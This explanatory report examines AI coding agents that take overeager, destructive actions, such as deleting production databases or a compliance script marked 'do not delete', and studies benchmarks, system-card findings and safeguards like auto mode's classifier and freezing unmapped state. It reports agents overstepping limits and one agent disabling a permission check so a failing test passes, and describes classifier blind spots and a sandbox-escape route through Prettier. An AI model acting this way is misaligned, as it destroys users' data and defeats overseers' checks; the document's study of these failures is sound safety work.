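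Another GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. Hyrax (2026) describes how Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost an entire production database, and the model then acknowledged that it had "mistakenly" run destructive integration tests. Such tests can be harmless on a dedicated test database, so the model may have mistaken the production database for a test one, or it may not have realised that the tests deleted anything. Its short apology is consistent with both possibilities and has the same weakness as the explanation Crane received.

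Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch both categories and block the action. An agent still has to tell them apart to choose its next step, because inspecting a volume doesn't give it permission to delete the volume.

### A benchmark for overeager actions

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often agents take overeager actions, which incidents alone can't show. Their definition of an overeager action, given earlier, depends on what the user authorised, so they have to settle that before the agent starts. Each scenario therefore comes with a list of *traps*, specific forbidden outcomes such as the deletion of a particular file. A program checks the record of the agent's actions and copies of the files from before and after the run, and counts the run as overeager if the agent triggered at least one trap. The benchmark scores task completion separately.

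They started from 101 hand-made scenarios in 24 categories. A generator produced five variants of each by changing the wording of the request, the files, the distractions, the traps, and how clearly the prompt marked the boundary. Every task had to have a solution that triggered no traps. They also ran a cautious script and an overeager script through each scenario, and kept the scenario only if the cautious script triggered fewer traps. That left 500 scenarios, on which they ran four agent products with up to six language models, for about 7,500 runs.

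A smaller experiment tested whether it helps to tell the agent where the boundary is. It used 76 scenarios, each with two prompts that differed only in whether they included a block stating what the user consented to. Every run used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also work with other companies' models.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs with the statement | Overeager runs without it |
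|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% in Qu and colleagues' abstract is from none of the 76 scenarios to 13. They think it happens because the agent has to infer the boundary from the situation when the prompt doesn't state it, and often infers one that is too permissive. When the prompt does state the boundary, the agent can compare each action with the text. They conclude that a benchmark which states the boundary in its prompts doesn't test this inference.

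The larger set of scenarios gives much less support to the idea that users can solve most of the problem with a sentence or two about scope. In that set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of the scenarios that said nothing about the boundary and 11.8% of those that stated it explicitly, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios in the smaller set by hand, and they treat the effect there as an upper bound. The smaller set was also unstable. When they generated it again with a different random seed, the 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 fell to 6.6%. An explicit boundary probably helps, but the size of the effect in the table is unreliable.

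One run from the larger set closely resembles the case of the five volumes. The agent was asked to clean up a directory, and the prompt said what was out of scope. A folder named `legacy` held a database script that had to be kept for compliance, next to a note that read "do not delete". The agent described the folder's contents as temporary leftovers, then deleted both the script and the note. The name "legacy" suggests rubbish, just as "staging" suggests test data, but in this run the agent also had a written warning.

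The statement of consent also differs from the instruction in the five-volume example. Much like a modifies clause, it sets out what the agent may do, so an agent that keeps to it doesn't have to find anything else. The instruction "Leave the customer records alone" gives the boundary in the user's terms, and the agent still has to work out where that boundary is. Even the 0.0% in the table is therefore no evidence that an agent can protect something it can't locate.

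#### Differences between agent products

The share of overeager runs depended more on the product than on the model. The table gives this share for the three models that Qu and colleagues tried in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
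| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to policy. They call the first three products permissive, with rates from 5.4% to 27.7%, and say that OpenHands, with rates from 0.2% to 4.5%, asks before it continues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its restraint didn't reduce how much it got done, at least in scenarios that always had a safe solution.

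The cause of the gap is less certain than its size. Qu and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts in every product, including OpenHands, to run thousands of scenarios unattended, so the gap can't come from a person clicking "no". It might come from the instructions each product gives its model, or from how readily each product ends its turn and hands control back, but the experiment doesn't separate these. It supports the claim that something about the product matters a great deal, but doesn't establish the stronger claim that asking the user prevents overreach.

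The advantage also doesn't hold for every type of task. In a repeat of the experiment with new variants, OpenHands was overeager in 20.0% of runs on clean-up tasks, compared with 8.0% for Claude Code, 9.3% for Codex CLI and 36.0% for Gemini CLI. There were only 25 clean-up scenarios, and the products ran with different sets of models, so these figures aren't a reliable ranking of the products. Freeing disk space is a clean-up task, though, and OpenHands's low overall rate is weak evidence of how it would handle one.

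#### What the rates leave out

The program that judges the runs is stricter than people are. Two annotators reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the program had flagged as overeager, and upheld 19 of those flags. They found no overeager runs that the program had missed. All six disagreements were in a category about files that change after an agent checks them but before it acts, so the reported rates of overeager behavior are somewhat too high, mostly because of that category.

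In other categories, the program may have missed some mistakes. One such category covers confusion between similar names, like the mistake behind "cancel my job", and no product triggered a trap in any of its 24 scenarios. Qu and colleagues attribute results like this to blind spots in their monitoring, for example when an agent proposes a forbidden action without carrying it out, or acts on a remote system that the monitor can't observe. That result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's incident.

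Most importantly for the five volumes, the benchmark measures missing authorisation in general, and an unknown mapping is only one cause of that. In one scenario, the user asked for a fix to a failing test, and the agent rewrote the function that checks visitors' permissions so that it checked nothing. Both the function's identity and its purpose were clear to the agent. Other categories cover passwords, software licences and package installation. Claude Code's 27.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent destroys a protected thing because it couldn't tell where that thing was, and the benchmark doesn't report that figure separately. Measuring it would also require adjusting the method, because the judge needs a list of forbidden outcomes, which the user with five volumes can't supply.

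### How often is the damage serious?

Counting overeager runs gives a needless edit the same weight as a lost database. Lim and Neo scored severity instead, and their results are milder. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one short, and had another AI model simulate the user and the computer from there. Each continuation led into one of three situations where the agent could overstep. They ran 900 audits across three recent models, and a judge scored each audit from 1 (least concerning) to 10. The averages were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3. About seven in ten audits scored 1.

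People reported the incidents because they went badly, so these averages help balance the picture. In the typical session, the agent did roughly what the user asked. However, the method may pull the scores down, because each audit had at most three exchanges, and Lim and Neo found that in some audits the agent never came across the opportunity to misbehave. An average can also hide rare disasters. If 999 sessions score 1 and the agent destroys a production database in the next, which scores 10, the average is 1.009.

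Developers have begun to measure destructive actions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidentally destroying data, and GPT-5.5 did better on it than earlier versions. OpenAI had trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone, which requires the agent to know which changes are its own.

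The same card describes a second test, which used recordings of coding sessions inside OpenAI. OpenAI replayed each session up to some point, let the model take the next turn in a simulated environment, and had a monitor grade the result from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than its predecessor did. This error is worrying for the agent with five volumes, because deleting volume A is safe only if the agent is right that it created A.

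Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached 4. NeuralTrust quotes OpenAI's later description of severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. At that rate, a company whose agents took 2,000 turns a day would see a case every five days on average. That rate may not apply elsewhere, since OpenAI warns that the figure reflects its internal use and isn't a direct measure of safety in other settings.

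The rates have risen as well as fallen from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's simulation, according to NeuralTrust. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section, with dedicated evaluations, on destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions, and it concluded from an analysis of the model's internal activity that the model was aware at the time that they were transgressive. An agent in that state hasn't mistaken production for staging, so a more accurate map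 of the server wouldn't stop it. A rule that blocks the deletion of unmapped volumes might, if something other than the agent's own judgement enforces it.

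## What does it cost to treat all unmapped state as frozen?

A rule that blocks every change to unmapped state also blocks harmless work, such as deleting volumes B and D.

### Mistakes that people notice

The standard argument for freezing comes from computer security. *Fail-safe defaults*, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, is that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, reprints their reasoning and then disputes it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that if somebody forgets an entry in a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate request and the user complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of prohibitions lets the system allow something it shouldn't, which looks just like normal use.

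If an administrator lists the volumes the agent may delete and forgets B, the agent leaves B alone, the user sees that the disk is still nearly full, and somebody adds B to the list. If the administrator instead lists the volumes the agent may *not* delete and forgets C, the agent deletes C and reports success. The company might find out months later, when a customer disputes an old invoice, and by then any backup of C may have expired.

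This argument holds only if the refusal is visible. If the agent is refused access, quietly finds a slower way to do half the job and reports that it has finished, nobody learns that a permission was missing. An agent that freezes unmapped state should therefore report what it left alone and why.

Massacci objects that refusing is safe only if the system is in a safe state while access is denied. He thinks Saltzer and Schroeder could assume this because they were mostly concerned with people reading stored information. If the system refuses a user's request for another file, the user still has everything they had before. When software controls physical objects, a refusal can leave them out of control. His examples are a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, which kept rebooting during an attack on its internet connection until the heating shut down, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of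 March 2019. In his account, the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, but nine seconds later it sent the aircraft into a dive, still relying on faulty sensor readings.

Neither example is a clear case of refused permission. Nobody was denied access to the heaters, and people eventually fixed the problem by disconnecting them by hand. Massacci has to ask what would have happened if the software had rejected manual control. In the aircraft example, the trouble began with bad sensor data, and "access denied" is his analogy for what followed.

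Refusing a deletion on the server leaves every volume as it was, which is the kind of outcome Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but the disk keeps filling up. If it runs out of space, the database may stop accepting new orders, and the company would lose customer records even though the agent hadn't touched any. Freezing is a safe default only as long as the company can tolerate leaving the server as it is.

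### The freeze as a linear program

Zhang and colleagues express the freeze as a planning problem that a computer can solve exactly. Each state of the world is a combination of values for a set of features, such as where a box stands and whether a carpet is clean. If the robot takes action a in state s, it earns a reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Call a state forbidden if any locked or unknown feature has a different value there from the one it had at the start. The best policy that never enters a forbidden state is the *safely-optimal policy*, and this linear program finds it:

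```
maximise   Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)
           summing over all states s and actions a

such that  Σ x(s′,a′) = γ Σ x(s,a) P(s′|s,a) + δ(s′,s₀)
           for every state s′

and        x(s,a) = 0
           for every forbidden state s and every action a
```

The unknown x(s,a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. An action taken after t steps counts as γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Since x is a weighted count, it can't be negative.

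The first line adds up the rewards. If the robot expects to take an action twice and the action earns 5 each time, that action contributes 10 to the total.

The second line keeps the counts consistent. The left side is the number of visits to s′, because the robot takes one action on each visit. The right side is the number of arrivals from any state, including s′ itself, discounted by one step. The last term, δ(s′,s₀), adds 1 if s′ is the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise. Without this line, the program could count rewards from states the robot cannot reach.

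The third line imposes the freeze by setting the number of visits to every forbidden state to zero. Together with the second line, it also rules out every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, because taking that action would produce some visits there. An action with a one in a million chance of changing an unknown feature is therefore ruled out, just like an action that is certain to change it.

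The five volumes fit this scheme if each has one feature that records whether it still exists. A is free, E is locked, and B, C and D are unknown. There are 32 possible states, one for each combination of deleted volumes, and the third line rules out 30 of them. The two that remain are the state with all five volumes and the state where only A is gone. With γ = 0.9, an agent that deletes A at once and then waits has x = 1 for the deletion and x = 9 for waiting with A gone, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on add up to 9. The second line holds for the state where A is gone, since 9 = 0.9 × (1 + 9).

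If the agent earns a reward for each 100 GB it frees, the program will choose this policy. If it earns a reward only when 200 GB are free, every permitted policy scores zero, so doing nothing scores just as well.

#### The two costs

The robot that has to reach a switch can run into both of the problems mentioned earlier, having no permitted route or only a needlessly slow one. Zhang and colleagues list four routes, and for every set of permissions that allows any route, the best one is among these four. The fastest dirties the carpet, and the other three go through a closed door that the robot doesn't know it may open. If it treats everything unknown as locked, it can't reach the switch. If the user then says that it may open the door but must keep the carpet clean, it has to go around all the boxes, which is the slowest of the four routes. It has to do this even if one of the boxes in its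 way contains nothing fragile.

The first drawback of freezing is avoidable failure. An agent that freezes every unmapped volume fails to reach 200 GB under all eight candidates for the set that holds customer records. In seven of them, at least one unmapped volume holds no records, so an agent that knew the mapping could safely delete it along with A and succeed. Failure is unavoidable only in the eighth, where B, C and D all hold records.

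The paper's experiments reveal less about the size of the second cost. Zhang and colleagues placed ten carpets on a six-by-six grid but kept them off two edges, so there was always a permitted path. They also scaled their results so that asking the user nothing useful always scored 1 and the best question scored 0. This scaling suits their aim of comparing ways to choose questions, but it hides how much longer or worse the frozen route was.

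#### What the program needs to know

The robot has a complete model of its world, so it can work out before its first step whether a permitted policy will get it to the switch. But an agent that checks each command only when it comes up might detach a volume, find that the next step would change something unmapped, and have to stop with the job half done, which could be worse than never having started.

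The exact method also doesn't scale well. Forty volumes would give about a trillion states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program can become intractable, and mention removing the unsafe actions from the model or attaching a heavy penalty to forbidden states. With a penalty, the rule is no longer absolute, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. They also mention approximate methods for larger problems, but these may not guarantee safety, optimality or both.

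A more basic limit is that the program protects only what the model represents. If nobody included a feature for the snapshots stored on C, losing them doesn't make a state forbidden. The rule freezes every unknown feature, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing state that the model has no feature for.

### Four ways to repair a dangerous plan

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) used freeing disk space as an example 32 years before PocketOS lost its volume. In its example, a user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Real planners had no definition of harm, so Weld and Etzioni proposed a small one that a planner could check.

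A user states a condition, and the agent must not make it false. To protect files that have no backup, the user would write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that every file f must either be on tape or still exist. Suppose the agent takes n actions. Let I₀ be its description of the world at the start, and Iⱼ its description after action j. Writing I ⊨ φ when φ follows from the description I, the agent obeys the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every instance φ of the condition,

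if I₀ ⊨ φ then Iⱼ ⊨ φ.

An instance is the condition applied to a particular file, such as `paper.tex`. If an instance was true at the start, it must be true after every action, but the agent has no duty to fix one that was already false. In Weld and Etzioni's example, the constraint is that Gore's files stay protected from readers, and the agent can leave a file readable if it already was.

An agent that does nothing obeys every such constraint, so the constraints can't contradict one another. They also take priority over orders. If the softbot could free the space only by deleting documents that have no backup, Weld and Etzioni want it to refuse. They add a weaker constraint, restore, which lets the agent change something as long as it undoes the change by the end, if the goal allows.

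Their planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time, and before it adds one, it compares each effect of that action with each constraint. Suppose it considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. The file would no longer exist, so the condition would be false unless the file was on tape. The planner can respond in four ways:

- *Disavow*: If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. That would be so if `paper.tex` had already been gone, but it exists.
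- *Confront*: Some effects happen only under a condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. For example, a clean-up script might delete only files marked as temporary, so the planner could remove the mark first. The `rm` command has no such condition.
- *Evade*: The planner can arrange for the constraint to hold in some other way. Here it can archive `paper.tex` to tape and then delete it.
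- *Refuse*: The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

With `paper.tex`, the planner therefore has to archive the file or refuse to delete it. An agent that knows less has fewer of these options. It can disavow an effect only if it knows the effect was already there, and confront one only if it knows what triggers it. It can archive a file without knowing what the file contains, but it needs somewhere to put the copy, and a user who said to leave the records alone may not have agreed to archiving. Refusing requires no knowledge, so an agent that knows very little about the system will refuse most of the time.

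Comparing an action's effects with the constraints takes little computation, and the amount grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. Weld and Etzioni point out that refusing an action sometimes speeds up planning, because it leaves fewer branches to explore. In other cases, the planner has to search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stops searching. A freeze can therefore make the user wait a long time to learn that the task was impossible.

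### The default inside the definition

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, so it can tell whether the condition holds for each file. Without that assumption, the agent doesn't know whether some conditions are true, and how the definition treats them depends on how someone happened to phrase the constraint.

Let customer(f) mean that file f contains customer data, and exists(f) that nobody has deleted it. Deleting a file changes the second fact but not the first, since it doesn't alter what the file contained. There are at least two natural ways to forbid the deletion of customer data:

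1. ¬customer(f) ∨ exists(f): the file is not customer data, or it still exists.
2. customer(f) ∧ exists(f): the file is customer data, and it exists.

With complete information, the two constraints have the same effect, because both forbid deleting a file of customer data and neither protects any other file. Now suppose that f exists but the agent doesn't know what is in it.

Under the first wording, the agent knows at the start that the condition is true, because f exists and that is enough to make the "or" true. After the deletion, f doesn't exist, so the agent could know the condition is true only if it knew that f wasn't customer data, which it doesn't. The constraint forbids the deletion because the agent would no longer know that the condition is true.

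Under the second wording, the condition doesn't follow from what the agent knows at the start, because f might not be customer data. The definition protects only conditions that do follow, so it doesn't apply to f, and the agent may delete the file.

| What the agent knows about the file | "Not customer data, or still exists" | "Customer data, and exists" |
|---|---|---|
| It is customer data | Deletion forbidden | Deletion forbidden |
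| It is not customer data | Deletion allowed | Deletion allowed |
| Nothing about its contents | Deletion forbidden | Deletion allowed |

An agent following the first wording therefore freezes unmapped files, while one following the second guesses about them, although neither wording mentions what the agent knows. The second wording is the dangerous one, even though it is arguably closer to what a user means by "leave the customer records alone".

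A simpler constraint has the same gap. Suppose the user writes dont-disturb(private(f)), and the agent doesn't know whether f is private. The agent never knew f to be private, so the definition permits publishing it, even though it may well have been private. The constraint protects only files the agent has already identified as private, which is how the first section defined guessing.

#### Checking every candidate

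The trouble comes from applying the definition to the agent's knowledge as a whole. The condition is then protected only if it was true in every situation the agent considered possible at the start, in which case it must still be true in all of them afterwards. If it was false in even one of those situations at the start, it loses protection in all the others.

It is safer to check the candidates one by one. In each situation the agent considers possible, if the condition is true before the action, it must be true after it. This check forbids publishing the file that may be private, because in one candidate it is private and publishing it would make the condition false. It also forbids deleting the file of unknown content under both wordings, because in one candidate the file is customer data. Any action that passes this check also passes the original definition, so the repair can only make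 the agent more cautious. It has the same effect as the freezing test, which also requires an action to be safe under every candidate.

The planner in the same paper is also more cautious than the definition. Suppose f must stay private and the planner considers an action that makes f readable to everyone. The effect contradicts the constraint, so the planner needs one of its repairs. It can't disavow the effect, because it doesn't know that f was already readable. If the effect has no condition to confront, and nothing else can satisfy the constraint, the planner must refuse. An agent that implemented the definition literally would publish the file in the same situation. This disagreement arises only when information is incomplete.

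Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume complete information, so none of this is a mistake in what they set out to do. They end with open questions, and the one they call most important is how to weaken both this assumption and the assumption that nothing but the agent changes the world.

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a planning language in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. Its hands-off constraint forbids a plan from changing whether a statement is true. The constraint applies even if the agent doesn't know at the start whether the statement is true, so it would stop a plan from changing a file's privacy when the agent doesn't know if the file is private. But in the paper's example, the constraint stops the agent from deleting any file, so the agent couldn't clear rubbish off a disk.

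Zhang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by putting unknown features in a separate category and stating what the robot does with them. Anyone reading their program can see the default and change it by moving a feature to another category.

### Why a literal freeze stops nearly everything

Most of the state on a real system is unmapped. Etzioni and colleagues had written descriptions of more than forty UNIX commands for Rodney, a softbot that worked on UNIX systems, but they still considered a complete model impossible. No agent knows the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach, and what it does know goes out of date as people log in and rename or delete things.

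A classical planner avoids this with the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything missing from its model is false. If the model doesn't list a volume as holding customer records, the planner assumes it holds none, which is a guess. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, write that the assumption is no longer valid in domains as complex as a UNIX filesystem or the internet, yet "the open-world assumption leads to paralysis". They say this in passing and don't test it, but it is plausible, because under an open-world assumption anything missing from the model might be true, so any volume might hold customer records.

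Almost every command on a real computer writes something besides its result. A shell may add the command to its history, and the operating system may log who ran it. Python saves compiled copies of the modules it loads. Many filesystems keep a journal of their own changes. On many Unix systems, even reading a file can update the record of when it was last read.

Suppose the server keeps its system log on volume B. When the agent deletes A, the system adds a line to that log, so the write set is {A, B} instead of {A}. B is unmapped, so the deletion fails the freezing test. Freezing therefore forbids the one deletion it seemed to allow, even though nobody would mind the extra log line.

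Applying the test to files instead of volumes helps somewhat, because the agent then has to check only the log file for protected data, not everything else on B. It still has to check the log, since logs sometimes contain customers' names and addresses. With smaller units, the test blocks fewer harmless actions, but the agent has many more units to classify.

Under a literal freeze, the agent may be unable to report that it is stuck. If its messages go into a conversation log on unmapped storage, sending one is a forbidden write. The argument from fail-safe defaults relied on people noticing a refusal, but this agent would refuse without telling anyone.

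The same difficulty shows up in the linear program. Zhang and colleagues include the current time among their examples of features. If nobody had told the robot that time was free to change, time would count as unknown, and every action, including waiting, would be forbidden because it leads to a state with a later time. The second and third lines together would then require x to be 0 for every action in the starting state. But the second line also requires at least one visit to the starting state, because the robot begins there. These requirements contradict each other, so the program would have no solution.

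Researchers didn't run into this problem because they had already decided, usually without comment, which changes didn't count. Zhang and colleagues assume the user's goal implies that the robot may change its own location, since it couldn't reach the switch otherwise. Rodney's planning language describes `wc`, a command that counts the characters, words and lines in a file, as giving the agent three pieces of information and changing nothing in the world. But on a system that records when files were last read, running `wc` can change that record. Rodney could run the command under a hands-off constraint only because nobody had included the timestamp in the model.

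## Which changes can be exempted from the freeze?

Rodney's designers exempted the timestamp from the freeze by leaving it out of the model, so nobody had to defend the decision. Designers can instead list their exemptions openly and check when each one fails. Three common exemptions are state that the agent created, state inside a declared workspace, and changes that the agent can undo.

Created state and workspaces are places. If X is the exempt state, the freezing test becomes

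(W ∖ X) ∩ (K ∪ U) = ∅,

where W ∖ X is everything the action may change outside X. This protects the customer records only if X holds none of them when the agent acts. An exemption for undoable changes doesn't need that condition, because it lets the agent change the records themselves, provided it can put them back.

### State the agent created itself

A new volume is empty, so it can't hold customer records. That is why the agent could rule out volume A, and Dafny exempts newly allocated objects for much the same reason. But this reasoning holds only at the moment of creation. Suppose the agent creates A at nine o'clock. At ten, a backup program picks A because it has the most free space, and writes an export of the customer database to it. At eleven, the agent remembers only that it created A, so it deletes the volume and the export with it.

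The agent can also cause this failure, for instance by copying customer records onto A before doing something that might change the original. So the exemption should end once the agent puts anything on A that it can't replace, or once another process can write there. On a shared server, backup programs and administrators may be able to write to a new volume from the start.

Anthropic's current rules for auto mode, in which a second language model, the *classifier*, reviews the coding agent's actions, set similar limits. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. It may not tear down a database or other stateful resource that it didn't create, unless the user named that resource. In shared scratch directories such as `/tmp`, the agent has to name each path it deletes. The classifier blocks deletion by age or by wildcard there, since a wildcard could also match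 files that other programs put there.

Anthropic's rules for Git, the version control system most programmers use, let the agent amend a commit (a saved version of the project) that it made in the current session. This exemption ends when the agent pushes the commit to a shared repository. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, but by then a colleague may have built on the commit.

The exemption also fails if the agent is wrong about what it created, as GPT-5.5 sometimes was. The classifier can't always catch this, because it receives the agent's commands but not their output. If a cluster assigned a job number in its reply, the classifier may be unable to match that number to the command that started the job. Anthropic concedes that when a user never mentioned a job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to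 keep hostile text in files and web pages away from the classifier.

### A declared workspace

A workspace is a directory, usually the current project's, where the user lets the agent change things freely. This exemption relies on the user's consent and doesn't establish that the directory is free of customer records. If the user keeps an export of the customer database in the project folder, the exemption covers that export too.

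People can easily draw the boundary in the wrong place. A user who starts an agent in their home directory may have included all their files in the workspace. A link inside the project can also point to a file outside it, so when Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, it follows each link and does not automatically approve a write that would land outside the workspace.

Sometimes a product's default boundary is too wide. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default workspace for its coding agent Codex includes `/tmp` as well as the current directory. The user's other programs keep files in `/tmp`, and the user may never have thought of those files as part of the project.

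#### Work that nobody has committed

Anthropic allows edits inside the project without review because people can check them later through version control. But Git can restore only committed work. Suppose a developer commits at noon, writes code for three hours, and then asks the agent to remove a failed experiment. The command `git reset --hard` would return the project's tracked files to their noon state, erasing the three hours of work. Auto mode checks the repository's status and then, by default, blocks such commands on the presumption that they discard uncommitted work.

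Git also has no copy of files it has been told to ignore. These commonly include installed packages, and credentials, which are ignored so that nobody publishes them by accident. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how an agent could put malicious code into an installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. The change might not appear in `git status`, and if the user's editor runs Prettier whenever they save a file, the malicious code would run outside the sandbox. Nobody would have reviewed the edit, even though it was inside the workspace and the project was under version control.

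This exemption depends on being able to undo changes, and OpenAI's defaults reflect that. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent write there. In any other folder, it recommends read-only access. Codex also makes the `.git` directory read-only, which OpenAI says is to prevent changes to hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically. Claude Code sends writes to that directory to its classifier. The directory also holds the project's history, so an agent that could write to it freely could destroy the copies that make its other edits reversible.

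### Changes that can be undone

Weld and Etzioni's *restore* constraint, mentioned earlier, allows temporary changes. Their example is restore(compressed(f)), which tells the agent to recompress any file that it uncompressed while working. Let I₀ be the agent's description of the world at the start, Iₙ its description after the last action, and G the user's goal. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every instance φ of the condition,

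if I₀ ⊨ φ then (Iₙ ⊨ φ or G ⊨ ¬φ).

Under restore, a condition that was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. Suppose the agent uncompresses an old mail file, searches it for a message and compresses it again. Dont-disturb would forbid this because the file is temporarily uncompressed, but restore allows it because the file is compressed again at the end. If the user had asked for an uncompressed copy in place of the old file, the goal would require the condition to be false, and the agent could leave the file uncompressed.

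Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's goal and the goal above restore. They reserve dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that the agent must never cause them. Restore expresses a background preference for tidiness, which they think a direct order should override. Their planner therefore looks first for a plan that reaches the goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes and drops any clean-up goal it can't achieve.

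This procedure is more permissive than the formula. Suppose the only way to free enough space is to delete a file that nobody can recover. The goal "have 200 GB free" doesn't require that file to be gone, so deleting it violates the constraint as written. The planner would delete it anyway, because it drops the tidying requirement before it drops the goal. Restore alone is therefore too weak to protect customer records, and a user who must not lose them needs dont-disturb.

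The planner can also leave a mess it could have avoided. If two actions would reach the goal and only one is reversible, it may choose the irreversible one, because it chooses before it plans the cleanup. Weld and Etzioni could have made it revisit that choice, but they feared that it would then have to search every possible plan.

Weld and Etzioni report that the problem didn't arise in the cases they had investigated, partly because "Most actions are reversible" in software and in kitchens. `compress` has `uncompress` as its inverse, and designers can make an environment easier to tidy by adding reversible commands. This is an observation, which they didn't check by counting actions, and they acknowledge that some changes can't be undone. It is plausible for software in general but not very reassuring for an agent that has to free disk space, because such an agent will mostly be considering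 deletions. Nobody could undo the deletions that the softbot made in their own disk-space example.

#### Where does the undo copy go?

An agent can make a deletion reversible by copying the data first. It doesn't need the mapping to do this, because it can copy a volume byte for byte without knowing what the volume holds. Copying doesn't fully solve the problem of unmapped state, though, because the agent also needs to know about the place where it puts the copy.

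Suppose the agent copies volume C onto the empty volume A and then deletes C. No data is lost, but A now holds the only copy of the older customer records, so it belongs to R. If the agent doesn't record this, it may later need more space, recall that it created A, and delete it. Each exemption seems reasonable on its own, but together they would destroy the records. The agent could have freed the same 100 GB by deleting A while it was empty.

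Copying C onto D would be worse, because D is unmapped and the copy might overwrite something the user needs. A user who said to leave customer records alone would probably object if the agent sent the copy to another company's storage service. A copy on the same volume as the original is no use if the agent deletes the volume, which is how PocketOS appeared to have lost its backups. The agent therefore has to know that the copy lies outside the write set of the deletion and of everything it does afterwards until nobody needs the copy.

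Claude Code makes undo copies automatically. Before each of the user's prompts, it records a checkpoint, which the user can later go back to. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that this doesn't reverse:

- Changes made by shell commands, which would include `rm`.
- Most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts.
- Most changes by the user or by other sessions.
- Changes to files that are links to other files.

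Claude Code warns the user when it skips linked files. It also deletes a session's copies about 30 days after saving the last one, unless the user changes the setting. The company that lost volume C might not notice for months, so even a complete copy could be gone by then.

Some of these gaps matter less because another safeguard covers the same changes. Shell commands have no checkpoint, but the classifier normally checks them before they run. Checkpoints cover the agent's own file edits, which skip the classifier. A subagent's edits inside the project usually get neither a checkpoint nor a classifier check. If a subagent overwrites a file that nobody has committed, the user can't get the old text back from a checkpoint or from Git.

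### How auto mode combines the exemptions

Claude Code used to ask the user before every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that default was safe, but nobody could start a large task and walk away. Auto mode divides actions into three tiers instead:

1. Tools that only read, such as those that open files or search text, run immediately. Users can add other actions to this list, but auto mode suspends very broad entries, such as permission to run any Python script.
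2. Edits to files in the project also run immediately, because version control makes them reviewable.
3. The classifier reviews everything else before it runs, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, that outputs yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the model processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. The input contains what the user wrote and which actions the agent took, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead to a bad decision.

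#### What counts as permission

Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and the classifier takes "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Like freezing, this rule puts the burden of justifying a change on whoever wants to make it.

The classifier first compares each action with a list of dangerous kinds, such as destroying data or changing shared infrastructure. It then looks for exceptions, and only after that checks what the user intended. This rule therefore matters mostly for actions that already look risky. If the classifier applied it literally to every action, it would block almost everything, because users rarely dictate commands.

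On the server with five volumes, the classifier should block the deletion of B because the agent didn't create B and the user never named it. The user can clear the block by replying "delete volume B", even though they may not know what B holds. But if the agent opens every file on D and finds only old experiments, that can't clear a block on deleting D, because the classifier doesn't receive the results.

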